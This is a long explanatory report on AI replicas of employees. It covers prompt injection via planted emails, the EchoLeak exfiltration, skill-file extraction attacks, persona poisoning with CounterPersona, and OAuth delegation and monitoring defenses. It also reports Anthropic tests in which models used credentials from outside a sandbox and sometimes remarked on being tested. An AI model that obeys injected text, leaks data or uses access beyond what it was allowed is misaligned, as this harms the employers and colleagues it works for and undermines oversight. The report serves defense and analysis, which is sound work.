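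The software developer Simon Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) lists its three parts: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker wrote, and a way to send data out. A replica connected to a live mailbox has all three. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft but makes the replica less useful. For example, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external emails out of some of Copilot's answers, but an account manager's replica that ignored external emails could not use what clients had written in them.

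Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking text from outsiders and instructing the model never to obey it. That is better than nothing, but it relies on the model to follow an instruction while an attacker works against it. Instructions to keep retrieved records secret failed against the strongest attack that He and colleagues tested. Cancelling tokens wouldn't solve the problem either, because in an injection attack nobody steals a token, and the replica uses its own in the usual way but for the wrong purpose.

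### Going beyond the task without an attacker

Agents sometimes use credentials that nobody meant them to have, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic tests for this by running a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

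That is a big improvement within one line of models. The percentages don't predict how often a replica would do the same at work, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to make the behavior easy. Mythos 5.2's output also mentioned the possibility of being in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A company could well build replicas on it.

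In some such cases, the model does not know it is crossing a boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

This is another reason to remove passwords from a replica's source material. If Ruth's replica can't open a budget file with its own token, it might find a colleague's password in an old chat and use that instead. The file system would then log the access under the colleague's name.

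### One payment, two logs

Suppose Tom asks Ruth's replica to pay a $4,200 invoice from a contractor, Larkfield Design. Ruth is allowed to approve such invoices, and the replica needs a token that the payment system will accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can get such a token by exchanging one it already has. The standard distinguishes two results, impersonation and delegation.

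To impersonate Ruth, the replica's software sends a token that represents her to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The server returns a new token for the payment system with Ruth as its subject, the person whose rights apply. The new token contains no reference to the replica. Jones and colleagues write that an agent that impersonates someone is "indistinguishable" from that person within the limits of the token.

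For delegation, the software sends two tokens, one for Ruth and one for the replica. Ruth's token can include a *may_act* field, which lists who is allowed to act for her, and the server can check it. If company policy permits, the server issues a token that still has Ruth as its subject but also identifies the replica in a field called *act*, for actor.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
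| Subject of the token | Ruth | Ruth |
| Actor in the token | None | Ruth's replica |
| Log line when the replica pays | Ruth paid Larkfield Design $4,200 | Ruth's replica, acting for Ruth, paid Larkfield Design $4,200 |
| Log line when Ruth pays in person | Ruth paid Larkfield Design $4,200 | Ruth paid Larkfield Design $4,200 |

If the invoice turns out to be false, an investigator who has only the first log can't tell whether Ruth or her replica paid it, and Ruth may get the blame. With the second log, the investigator knows to look at the replica's conversations. Tom's name is in neither log, because the payment used Ruth's authority. The company can trace the request to him only if it also keeps a record of who asked the replica for what.

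Delegation also helps before a payment is made. A payment system that can recognize the replica can let Ruth approve invoices up to $10,000 and her replica only up to $500, or ask Ruth to confirm anything the replica requests. Under impersonation, the system can't apply separate rules because it can't tell which requests come from the replica.

The same standard can help prevent the leaks that happen when a replica with too much access searches files. To answer a question from Tom, the replica can request a token with Tom as the subject, and the file system will then apply Tom's permissions instead of Ruth's.

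Delegation doesn't stop theft or prompt injection. If a thief uses a stolen delegation token, the log shows the line in the second column, as if the replica had paid. If a planted email persuades the replica to pay, the log is accurate but the payment is still fraudulent. A payment system whose builders ignore the *act* field will write the same line in both cases. A replica that signs in with Ruth's own password, or works through a browser where she is already logged in, bypasses the exchange and looks like Ruth.

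### Unfinished standards for agent identity

Companies can use delegation today, but they don't all do it the same way. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal by an independent author, that existing standards don't represent delegation consistently across kinds of token. The standards also have no agreed way to classify the actor, so a payment system at another company might not be able to tell from the token whether the actor is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent.

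The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard that many websites use, published a paper on agent identity in October 2025 that favored explicit delegation over impersonation. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to AI agents. A standard protects a company only once the mail, file and payment systems its replicas use have adopted it.

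Longer chains of agents are harder to record. If Ruth's replica asks a purchasing agent to pay the invoice, the token can list the purchasing agent as the current actor and the replica as an earlier one. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a paper posted to a mailing list, argues that someone with two or more genuine tokens could combine their entries into a chain that never happened, because the entries aren't separately protected against tampering. This would probably mislead an investigator more than a payment system, because the standard requires systems to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request.

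### Narrow scopes, short lifetimes and human approval

Jones and colleagues recommend limiting what a token allows and how long it lasts. A replica that only schedules meetings needs access to Ruth's calendar, not her mail. Builders can easily ask for too much by mistake, because a token request covers every combination of the permissions and systems it lists. If a builder lists "read" and "write" as permissions and the calendar and the payment system as systems, the request includes permission to write to the payment system, even if the replica only needs to read from it.

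Narrow scopes can't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions a replica needs. A replica that answers questions about Ruth's correspondence has to read her mail, and the same permission lets an attacker read her password-reset links. In the Drift case, the thieves found valuable information in customer records that a sales tool reasonably needed to read.

Short lifetimes limit the value of a stolen token. Tokens in the standard's examples last between one minute and one hour, so a thief who stole only one of these would soon have to steal another. But the Drift thieves also had refresh tokens. Jones and colleagues say that a program may need a refresh token when it has to work while the user is absent, which is what people want from a replica. Even a one-minute lifetime doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the replica has a valid token when it reads the planted text.

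Cancelling access can take longer than an administrator expects. Under the standard, the new token is not closely tied to the one the program traded for it. Unless the company links the two, the replica's payment token may keep working until it expires, even after the company cancels Ruth's original token.

GitGuardian advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent touches important systems such as databases. If someone checks the request, approval stops a single planted email from making a replica send money. It works less well when the request looks normal. If a criminal has planted a false note about a supplier's new bank account, Ruth will see a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and her own replica's recommendation. In the frauds at Arup and Fideuram, real people with the right authority sent the money. Approval also wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the data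 leaked when a program loaded an image, and nobody would think to require approval for that.

### TrendAI's monitoring rules

Gelfand and colleagues at TrendAI consider token theft the main risk for replicas that work mostly through tools. They propose five rules that a company could apply from the first day, using records it already has, but they don't report testing the rules. The last column is an assessment of each rule's weak point.

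| What triggers an alert | What TrendAI would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone questions the replica within five minutes of the employee using a door badge somewhere else | Call the employee; suspend the replica if they don't confirm | Replicas exist to answer while the employee is elsewhere |
| The replica is active after the employee has left the company | Suspend it and review every question since | Covers only former staff |
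| Someone exports far more data in 24 hours than normal, for example ten times the average | Block the export and investigate the account | A patient thief can stay below the limit |
| Someone uses the replica outside the employee's normal working hours | Check with the employee the next business day; replace credentials if they don't confirm | Colleagues in other time zones set it off, and a thief can work office hours |
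| The replica approves more than the employee normally does | Hold the approval until a person checks it | Misses fraud in normal amounts |

The badge rule seems to be based on a sensible check for ordinary accounts, where a login in Singapore just after a badge swipe in London suggests a stolen password. The rule would raise an alert nearly every time the replica answered a colleague's question. It would make more sense to apply it to the person asking, or to anyone who signs in as the employee to change the replica's settings.

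The export rule is easy to evade. If people normally export 300 records a day, a thief could take 2,900 a day without an alert, or about 20,000 in a week. More seriously, the rule covers only activity on the replica's platform. A thief who takes the replica's tokens can use them directly in the mail or customer system, as the Drift thieves did with Salesforce, and the platform would have nothing to record. The company has to monitor those systems as well.

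The approval rule is the most useful of the five because it holds the payment until someone reviews it, while the after-hours rule can give a thief a whole night to act. Fideuram's first payment went out on the same day as the first message. The approval rule depends on delegation, since the payment system must identify a request as the replica's before it can compare the amount with the replica's usual ones. It would also miss small frauds. If Ruth normally approves invoices of up to $10,000, her replica could pay a false one for $9,000 every month until somebody compared the invoices with the work done.

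## Who controls copies made without consent or kept after someone leaves?

A company can monitor or switch off a replica only if it knows that the replica exists and where all the copies are. Anyone with enough of a person's writing can build an unauthorized replica on a laptop, and a replica built by the company can keep working after the modeled employee has left. Some employees resist by using tools that make the copies worse. EU and Chinese law give employees rights over such copies, but an employee who can't prove that a copy exists will struggle to use those rights.

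### Who could make a copy?

A colleague could copy someone without their consent, using messages the colleague already has. For example, Tom could give COLLEAGUE.SKILL two years of his conversations with Ruth, all of which he is allowed to read. A security team would at most see him saving his own chats. An administrator who can export whole mailboxes could make a better copy, because it would also draw on Ruth's messages to everyone else.

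An outsider can start building a replica from public material. *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, a June 2026 story by Luo, Tang and Han for the Chinese business news group Caixin, describes a "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" based on the books and interviews of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions. The skill appeared online in April 2026, shortly after his death. COLLEAGUE.SKILL has a setting for public figures that downloads video subtitles and transcribes recordings. Unlike a well-known chief executive, a payments clerk has probably published very little, so an outsider would first have to steal the clerk's messages.

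Zhou and colleagues write that responsible use requires the person's explicit participation and limits on how long anyone keeps the data. But they leave consent to a separate review, which someone working alone can skip.

Copying a skill file takes seconds, and the copy works as well as the original. Fine-tuned weights are also files, but using them requires a matching base model and a computer that can run it.

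Someone who can only question the replica may be able to get the file too. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed a popular skill in a coding agent and tried to make the agent print it, using five commercial models and up to three tries per request. Plain requests produced the complete text word for word in 48% of cases on average, and the most effective kind did so in 72%. The same approach worked on the ChatGPT and Claude websites. The stolen skill was public and helps users find other skills, so a model might print it more readily than a file about a real person.

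The best protective instructions stopped exact copies, but paraphrases still gave away much of the content. A program that screened incoming requests blocked all 120 of the researchers' attacks and none of 120 ordinary questions. That is a good result against known attacks, but an attacker can easily keep trying new wordings and needs only one to work.

### AntiSkillBench

How much someone learns from a stolen skill file depends on how much of the person it contains. *When Agents Learn to Be You*, published in August 2026, measures this with a benchmark called AntiSkillBench.

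The researchers invented 50 people, each with a profile of demographic facts, background, personality and communication style. For each person, a language model wrote 50 questions that the person might ask an AI assistant and extended each into a three-round conversation. This produced 2,500 conversations with 7,500 messages from the invented users, or 150 per person.

The researchers then turned each person's conversations into a skill file by three methods. In the direct method, a model writes the file in one step. In the three-stage method, it lists the person's attributes, derives rules of behavior from them, and writes the file. The third method follows the part of COLLEAGUE.SKILL that captures a person's manner. One pass summarizes how the person talks and makes decisions, and a second turns the summary into a layered description. GPT 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each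 wrote files and then used them to play the person.

The benchmark has three measures:

- *Skill Coverage* is the share of the profile's traits that an AI judge finds in the file. It estimates what a thief could learn by reading it.
- *Field QA accuracy* is the share of direct questions about the person, such as their job or personality, that an agent using the file answers correctly.
- *VocabGain* measures how much the file makes the agent write like the person.

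For VocabGain, the researchers list words and phrases typical of the person and count how many turn up in the agent's writing:

VocabGain = (hits with the file − hits with no information) / (hits with the full profile − hits with no information)

Suppose an agent uses 10% of a person's typical phrases when it knows nothing about them, 30% with the skill file and 50% with the full profile. The skill file adds 20 of the 40 percentage points that the full profile adds, so its VocabGain is 50%. VocabGain is negative if the file makes the imitation worse.

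Across all models and methods, the files kept 55% to 66% of the profile traits and about 86% to 92% of the communication traits, but far fewer demographic facts. With GPT 5.4, the direct method's files contained 2.4% of the demographic facts, yet agents using those files answered 29.4% of the demographic questions correctly. The agents may have guessed some answers, such as a person's gender, and inferred others from clues elsewhere in the file. Deleting a name and an age therefore doesn't make a skill file anonymous.

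The researchers tested three protections, each of which changes the conversations before anyone makes a file from them. The most effective was sanitizing, in which a model rewrites each message in a neutral form, such as a short command or a bulleted list, and removes personal details that the task doesn't need. In this table, the first figure is for the original conversations with GPT 5.4 and the second is for the sanitized ones.

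| How the file was made | Skill Coverage, all traits | Skill Coverage, communication traits | Field QA accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage method | 66.2% → 51.7% | 92.0% → 67.1% | 56.0% → 47.5% | 31.3% → 9.7% |
| Direct method | 63.6% → 51.7% | 92.0% → 67.1% | 54.2% → 40.6% | 29.4% → 9.0% |
| COLLEAGUE.SKILL method | 55.2% → 48.3% | 88.0% → 72.0% | 50.2% → 44.6% | 19.4% → 14.4% |

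Sanitizing left about half of the traits in the file, so it protects privacy only weakly. It did more against impersonation, cutting VocabGain by two-thirds under two of the methods. But an employee would have to write every message in this flat style, and messages already sent would not change.

Adding false personal details to the end of each conversation worked less well, leaving coverage between 53% and 59%. The last defense, a hidden marker, could help prove copying but doesn't prevent it. The researchers planted a rare habit in the conversations, such as adding a short note about mood after a request to check a number, and looked for it in the files and in the agents' behavior. Under the three-stage and direct methods, the marker survived in at least 96% of files, and agents showed the habit in 40% to 83% of tests. Under the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method, it survived in 30% to 40% of files,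 and agents never showed it. The researchers think this method generalized the habit into a tendency to verify things and lost the detail that made it recognizable.

These results may not carry over to real employees. A language model invented the people's messages and was told to reflect each key characteristic in at least five questions, so the files may have been easier to fill than they would be from a real person's chats. An accountant's emails, for example, might contain no clue about where the accountant grew up. On the other hand, a real mailbox holds far more than 150 messages. GPT 5.4 also did the judging, including of its own files, and no human checked whether the imitations were convincing.

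### Tools that make expertise vague

Within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL becoming popular in spring 2026, Deng Xiaoxian, a Chinese developer with a legal background, released a tool to resist it. Some employers had begun asking staff to write down their own expertise as skills, and Deng's tool rewrites these skill files, replacing the valuable parts with statements that are correct but useless. Luo and colleagues report that the tool drew more than 4 million views in four days.

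kokimemo, in *Anti-distill Skill*, the maker's own description of the tool, lists three settings. The mild one keeps about 80% of the core knowledge, for employers who read what they receive, and the severe one keeps about 40%, for those who only check that something arrived. The tool also saves a full version for the employee. That private copy creates a security risk of its own, because a neat summary of how the company's systems fail and who approves what may now be on a personal laptop.

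The tool protects only what the employee is asked to write. An employer that keeps the employee's emails and chats can build the replica from those instead.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2027) try to solve that problem in *CounterPersona*. They assume that the employee can add new records but can't change or delete old ones. Their system uses the employee's past messages to estimate which way the employee leans on 16 traits, such as calm or volatile, and blunt or polite. It reverses all 16 and writes a few natural-sounding messages that express the opposite character. It then revises them so that each odd choice looks like a lasting habit instead of the result of a bad day.

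The test used ten sent emails from each of 10 Enron employees, with two fake ones added. It also used 10 fictional people from a set of crowd-written chats, with one short conversation added to each. Four tools then built one skill file from the original records and another from the altered ones, and three AI judges rated how much the two files differed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Added material | Difference, chats | Difference, Enron emails |
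|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new messages | 23.6 | 20.1 |
| Messages written to act "opposite", without the 16 traits | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| CounterPersona | 64.2 | 43.5 |

The first row shows that adding any material changes the file by about 20 points, so CounterPersona's real effect on email is closer to 23 points than to 43.5.

On one chat profile, the researchers also told the tools to ignore unnatural or unsupported content. The difference then ranged from 10.9 to 68.9 depending on the tool, so some tools could mostly filter out the fake messages. A separate filter for odd-looking text deleted 77% of the fake material and 28% of the person's real messages, but still left a difference of 47.3.

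Scale is a bigger problem for the method. The fake text made up about 20% of each altered archive. An employee with 10,000 sent emails of similar length would need about 2,500 fake ones to match that, and colleagues would receive them unless the employee sent them somewhere harmless. A company could also avoid the fake emails by building the replica only from those sent before a certain date. Adding new emails also doesn't change a copy that a thief has already taken.

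For the employer, this is poisoning, whatever the motive. Anyone who can add messages to an executive's mailbox could use the same approach to make the executive's replica more careless or more eager to please.

### When the person leaves and the replica stays

A company usually closes a departing employee's accounts, but it can keep the replica. China Daily quotes a commenter who complained that a person's "digital ghost" then keeps "working for the boss for free". The company in Shandong that kept a replica of a human resources specialist after she resigned at least had her permission, and she found the idea "kind of fun", according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). But she could consent only to the use of her own information. Her old chat logs probably include what other employees told her about pay, illness or disputes, and the published reports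 don't mention anyone asking for their consent.

Nearly a year after Li Yao (a pseudonym) resigned as a video editor, old colleagues told her that the company's ads still used her voice, which it had cloned with AI without her permission. A cloned voice isn't a full replica, but her case shows how people find out about such copies. She had no access to the company's systems and might never have known if her colleagues hadn't told her.

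A replica that keeps running after the employee's accounts are closed gives an attacker several openings. Suppose Ruth resigns and the IT department disables her login. If her replica has its own account, or uses a key that someone pasted into a settings file, it may still be able to read the project folders. If the payment system requires Ruth to confirm the replica's requests, the company must either stop those payments or let someone else confirm them, and a busy administrator may switch off the check instead. A colleague in another office may not know that Ruth has left, and an attacker using that colleague's account can keep questioning the replica.

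The replica's information also goes out of date. If a supplier changed banks after Ruth left, the replica might give a new employee the old account details, and nobody can easily ask Ruth whether they are still right.

A company can keep an employee's knowledge without keeping a replica of the person. A software engineer in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that the engineer's team had turned its shared security rules into skills that check new code. The engineer said this captured the team's experience and was not "distilling a specific person". Ruth's employer could do something similar with a work-only file. A current employee would review it, remove Ruth's name and manner, and become responsible for it. If the file needs access to any systems, the company can issue new credentials with narrower permissions.

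Employees can also take replicas with them when they leave. A salesperson could email a skill file to a personal account on their last day, and the file would contain the employer's pricing rules along with the salesperson's own habits. Closing the salesperson's work account afterwards would not get the file back.

### What deletion involves

Deleting a replica requires finding every place where its parts are stored. A vendor that removes the chat window from its website may leave all those parts in place.

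| What remains | What the company has to do | What can survive anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens and keys | Cancel each one at the system that issued it, including refresh tokens | A token already exchanged for another system, until it expires |
| Source files | Delete the emails, chats and exports collected for the replica | Originals that the law requires the company to keep |
| Search index | Delete every passage taken from those files, and its list of numbers | Old versions of the index, and temporary copies |
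| Skill file | Delete it from every machine that has installed it, along with archived versions | Copies that people emailed or uploaded |
| Memory and logs | Delete notes about the person and records of conversations | Notes in other people's replicas |
| Backups | Wait until new backups replace the old ones, and repeat the deletion after any restoration | A whole replica, if someone restores an old backup |
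| Fine-tuned weights | Delete the adapter or model, including versions saved during training and copies at the vendor | Copies that someone downloaded, or that the company merged into another model |

Companies should cancel the replica's tokens first, because this takes minutes and ends its access to other systems even if some of its files survive. Backups take the longest. Companies generally can't remove one person from a backup of an entire system, so they need a list of deletions to apply again whenever they restore one. Without that list, they can accidentally create the kind of restored replica that Gelfand and colleagues warn about.

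Removing someone from other people's replicas is harder still. At a firm like Josh Bersin's, where everyone has a replica, Ruth's emails to 44 colleagues are also in their mailboxes. If the firm deletes Ruth's replica, a colleague's replica may still quote her opinion of a client. Removing her from every colleague's replica would damage the colleagues' own records, and no vendor has published a method for doing it.

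### Can a model forget one employee?

Deleting a file of weights is simple, but it is much harder to remove one person's data from a model the company wants to keep, a process researchers call machine unlearning.

For most replicas, the company can avoid the problem by training a separate adapter for each employee. When Ruth leaves, it deletes her adapter and goes back to a base model that was not trained on her mailbox. Unlearning matters if the company trained one model on a whole department, as it might for a team replica, or merged Ruth's adapter into a shared model.

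The reliable solution is to retrain the shared model without Ruth's data. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to do this with less computation. The method splits the training data into parts and trains a model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. A company has to set this up before the first training run, and each model learns from less data, which can make its answers worse.

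Most methods for large language models take a shortcut and adjust the finished weights so that the model stops producing certain facts. It is hard to show that the facts have gone, since a model that declines to answer a question may still produce the answer if someone asks differently. *TOFU*, a 2024 benchmark, fine-tuned models on facts about fictitious authors and then tried to make them forget some of those authors, but none of the basic methods it tested was effective. In 2026, Szep and colleagues had some success in making models forget particular personal details from hospital records, but their goal was to reduce leaks, which is easier than removing every trace. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in the same year that fine-tuning could make models reproduce long passages of books that they had rarely reproduced before. Someone who steals the weights of a model that has supposedly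 forgotten Ruth could try fine-tuning it to recover facts about her.

Unlearning also requires whoever holds the weights to cooperate. Wang and colleagues point out that an employee trying to resist copying has no control over the training, and they cite earlier work showing that unlearning doesn't satisfy every goal of deletion. As of late 2026, unlearning can be a useful extra measure for a shared model, but a company should delete or retrain the weights before telling a former employee that it has erased their data.

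### Who owns what an employee knows?

Employers can reasonably claim emails and reports, because employees write them on paid time and many contracts say that work products belong to the company. But Yu Zehui, a lawyer in Beijing, told Luo and colleagues that such a clause doesn't automatically let the employer use someone's personal information or personality traits to train AI indefinitely.

Employees have the strongest claim to knowledge they never wrote down, like a sense of which client is about to complain. In China Youth Daily's *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护* (2026), an article on employees' digital rights, the labor scholar Fan Wei argues that this tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the worker. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, would let the company make reasonable use of knowledge the employee developed mainly through its resources and while doing the core job.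 The more the knowledge reflects the employee's own character and creativity, Chen argues, the more the rights should belong to the employee, and the company should need consent and pay compensation.

Chen's test is sensible but hard to apply, because the same ten years of practice produced both kinds of knowledge. COLLEAGUE.SKILL's separate work and persona files offer a rough boundary. The company has a stronger claim to the work file than to the persona file, but the work file can also hold judgment that took the employee a career to develop.

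Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become 'skills'* that the law leaves this knowledge in a gap. Data protection law covers personal data and intellectual property law covers authored works, but a way of judging a situation may be neither. They also worry about responsibility, because people may take a replica's output as the modeled employee's own view. The employee can't correct that output or control how anyone uses it. A former employee could therefore be blamed for a fraudulent approval that an attacker obtained from the replica months after the employee left.

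Wang Tianyu, a labor law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would let workers share the profits through "data dividends". That could make employees more willing to be copied. To work out the payments, the company would also need to record when anyone uses a replica, and a security team could use the same record to spot misuse.

Clients and colleagues wrote half of the conversations in Ruth's mailbox, so they have a claim too, which this debate mostly ignores. An agreement between Ruth and her employer doesn't give either of them the right to use what a client said in confidence however they like.

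### Consent and erasure in the EU and China

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a person's emails and chats, and to a skill file about an identifiable employee. An employer needs a legal ground for using them. Consent is a weak ground because the law requires people to give it freely, and an employee asked by a boss may feel unable to refuse. The employer can instead claim a legitimate interest, such as keeping a project running, but must weigh it against the employee's interests, and the employee can object.

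The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure. Ruth can ask her former employer to delete her data if it no longer needs the data for the original purpose, if she withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, or if the company used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The company might therefore be allowed to keep Ruth's old emails in an archive but not to run a replica built from them.

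The law is less clear about model weights, because nobody can look through them and find Ruth's data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, wrote in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It added that regulators could order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully.

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process staff data without consent when this is necessary for managing human resources, such as running payroll. In *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market*, a May 2026 Caixin story by Qu and Han, Beijing lawyer Song Xiaoran says that training AI goes beyond this and needs specific, clearly defined authorization, and that employees can restrict the use of their information after they resign. Luo and colleagues report that experts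 still disagree about whether a clone of a former employee could count as necessary for managing human resources. The law also requires companies to delete data once its original purpose is over. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may keep the data but may only store and secure it. On a strict reading, a company that can't remove Ruth from a shared model would have to stop running the model.

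Employees in China may also rely on the Civil Code, which protects a person's image and voice. Wang Tianyu says an AI-generated voice or linguistic style may infringe someone's rights if the public can recognize the person. This requirement helps a celebrity more than Ruth, because only a few dozen colleagues would recognize her way of writing.

Regulators and courts have dealt mostly with related questions. A draft Chinese regulation on digital humans would make providers and users share duties such as disclosing an AI's identity. In April 2026, a Hangzhou court ruled that a company could not cut a worker's pay and then dismiss the worker because AI could do the job more efficiently, but the ruling didn't address who may copy a worker.

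The greatest obstacle is proving that a copy was made. Few companies will admit that they trained a model on a particular person, Yu says, and former employees can't search the company's systems. A hidden marker in their messages might have helped, but AntiSkillBench found that it mostly disappeared under the COLLEAGUE.SKILL method. Li Yao spends her evenings scrolling through video ads, listening for her own voice. She takes screenshots and reports the ads to the platforms, but new versions soon replace the ones they delete.

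## Why do colleagues trust a replica, and how can they check whom they are dealing with?

Colleagues trust a replica mainly because they trust the person it is named after, and a run of good answers adds to that trust. Suppose Tom gets a message in Ruth's name telling him that the Larkfield Design invoice is fine to pay. He could misjudge it in three ways:

- He takes the replica for Ruth and believes she typed the message.
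- He knows the replica wrote it but takes its answer for Ruth's decision, though Ruth has never heard of the invoice.
- He understands what the replica is and how far to rely on it, but someone has hijacked or poisoned it.

A label reading "Ruth's AI" would keep Tom from thinking he is talking to Ruth. He still wouldn't know whether she agrees with the replica, and a hijacked replica would carry the same label.

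### The Wade test

*The Wade Test*, by Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, describes an experiment at Zapier, an American software company with more than 700 employees. The researchers trained a bot on the Slack messages, emails and public statements of the chief executive, Wade Foster. They collected questions from 105 employees, got answers from both Foster and the bot, and asked the employees to tell them apart. The paper presents this as a Turing test for one particular person, since the bot has to pass as Foster and not just as a human.

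The employees were right 59% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. Knowing Foster helped only a little. *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) reports that people who had been at Zapier for three years or more scored 62%, and newer staff 58%. All of them knew a bot had written some of the answers, so, like the friends who judged copies in the imitation tests, they were probably harder to fool than people at work.

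The employees also rated answers as less useful when they believed the answers came from the bot, even when Foster had written them. A second study found the same among 218 people who read real answers from company earnings calls and answers by an AI tool that imitated the chief executives. These readers had no connection to the speakers.

These ratings don't prove that people marked the answers down because they suspected AI. An employee may also decide that a bot wrote an answer because they find it vague.

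Foster's own reaction is more useful for judging replicas. He never read an answer and thought it wasn't him, but he sometimes thought "I kind of disagree". He could usually trace those answers to something he had once written, without the context that had made it true, and his staff could not have noticed that the context was missing.

Zapier was considering whether to let employees consult the bot, and Foster said it would need disclaimers so that nobody took its answers as his directives. He also drafts some of his own messages with AI, and his rule is that he must stand by everything he sends. It makes sense to treat a message as Foster's decision if he has read and sent it, even if software drafted it, but not an answer he has never seen, however much it sounds like him.

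### Whose view is it?

Tom may doubt an answer from Ruth's replica without being able to tell why it seems wrong. *From Role to Person*, by Hugo Andersson and Niklas Elmqvist, lists three possible causes. The replica may have an incomplete picture of Ruth, Tom may not know Ruth's view as well as he thinks, or the language model may have made something up.

Tom can check the replica's answers by asking Ruth, so Andersson and Elmqvist go too far when they conclude that colleagues, who have no independent access to the person's views, can never learn when such an agent is likely to be wrong. But Tom turned to the replica because Ruth was busy, and checking up on it may feel like questioning her. A company could spare him this by showing Ruth twenty of her replica's answers each week and publishing how many she would not have given.

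*Work Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems for professional work, proposes a stricter test. The replica and the person judge the same new cases from comparable information, and researchers compare the replica with an agent that has only the person's preferences. If the two agents do equally well, the replica has captured nothing distinctive about how the person decides.

A replica's ordinary errors also make an attack harder to notice. If someone has poisoned the replica and it gives Tom an odd answer about a supplier, he will probably assume it is just imitating Ruth imperfectly. The weekly review would catch this only if the sample happened to include the poisoned subject.

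Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that a replica should separate what the person wrote from what the software has inferred, and show the source. If the replica writes "Ruth approved this supplier in her email of March 3", Tom can open the email and check, whereas he can tell from "Ruth would probably approve this supplier" that nobody has decided yet. Sources help less against poisoning, because a replica can also cite a forged document, although Tom may notice if a forged email came from outside the company.

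Colleagues may also trust a replica because it represents their manager. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports on six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. One manager preferred a clone to a human stand-in because "it's your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". Another thought a clone would have more authority than a member of staff when making official announcements. A third said the real manager still had to appear when the stakes were high. These are opinions about imagined software, but they suggest that some people would trust a clone more than the boss's human assistant.

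### Names and job titles

Sandle (October 2026) warned in *When AI becomes 'Sally from accounts'* that giving an AI agent a name, a job title and a personality could make it dangerously easy to trust. The software company Lattice had already announced AI "employees" in summer 2024 and withdrew some of their planned "rights" after a backlash, according to Fortune (2026).

The most direct evidence on presenting AI as a colleague comes from an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). As Krass describes it in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, they recruited 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and gave each 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. Every group received the same documents, but one was told that an unnamed AI tool had produced them, another that a human team member called Alex had, and a third that an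 AI team member called Alex-3 had.

Across all the managers, the differences were not statistically significant. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports a difference among the roughly 23% whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts. In that group, managers who thought Alex-3 had done the work caught about 16% fewer errors, and were more likely to ask somebody else to check it, than those who thought it came from a tool.

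BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), puts the drop at 18% and doesn't mention that the overall result was null. It also reports that managers' sense of their own accountability fell by 9 percentage points, while the share of blame they gave the AI rose by 8.

The effect may be real, but it is based on few people. Krass counts 813 reliable responses. If 23% of those came from companies with AI on the org chart, the finding depends on about 190 managers, roughly 60 in each of three groups. An effect that appears only in a subgroup often disappears when someone repeats the study.

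Wiles thinks these managers passed the work along because they had stopped treating it as their job, not because they trusted Alex-3 more. That makes "dangerously easy to trust" a slightly inaccurate diagnosis, though an attacker benefits either way. It is also unclear what the result implies for a replica, which has a human colleague's name and an AI label. The managers were most careful with documents by the human Alex, but nobody has tested whether the name or the label would decide how carefully people check a replica.

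*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) cites research showing that people also check AI output less carefully under time pressure and on complex tasks, which is often when errors are most likely. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that it is harder and more expensive to keep people checking AI that rarely fails, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If Ruth's replica gives one bad answer in 500, Tom will probably have stopped checking long before it arrives. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning a replica so that it behaves normally on every subject but one.

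### Don't people distrust AI anyway?

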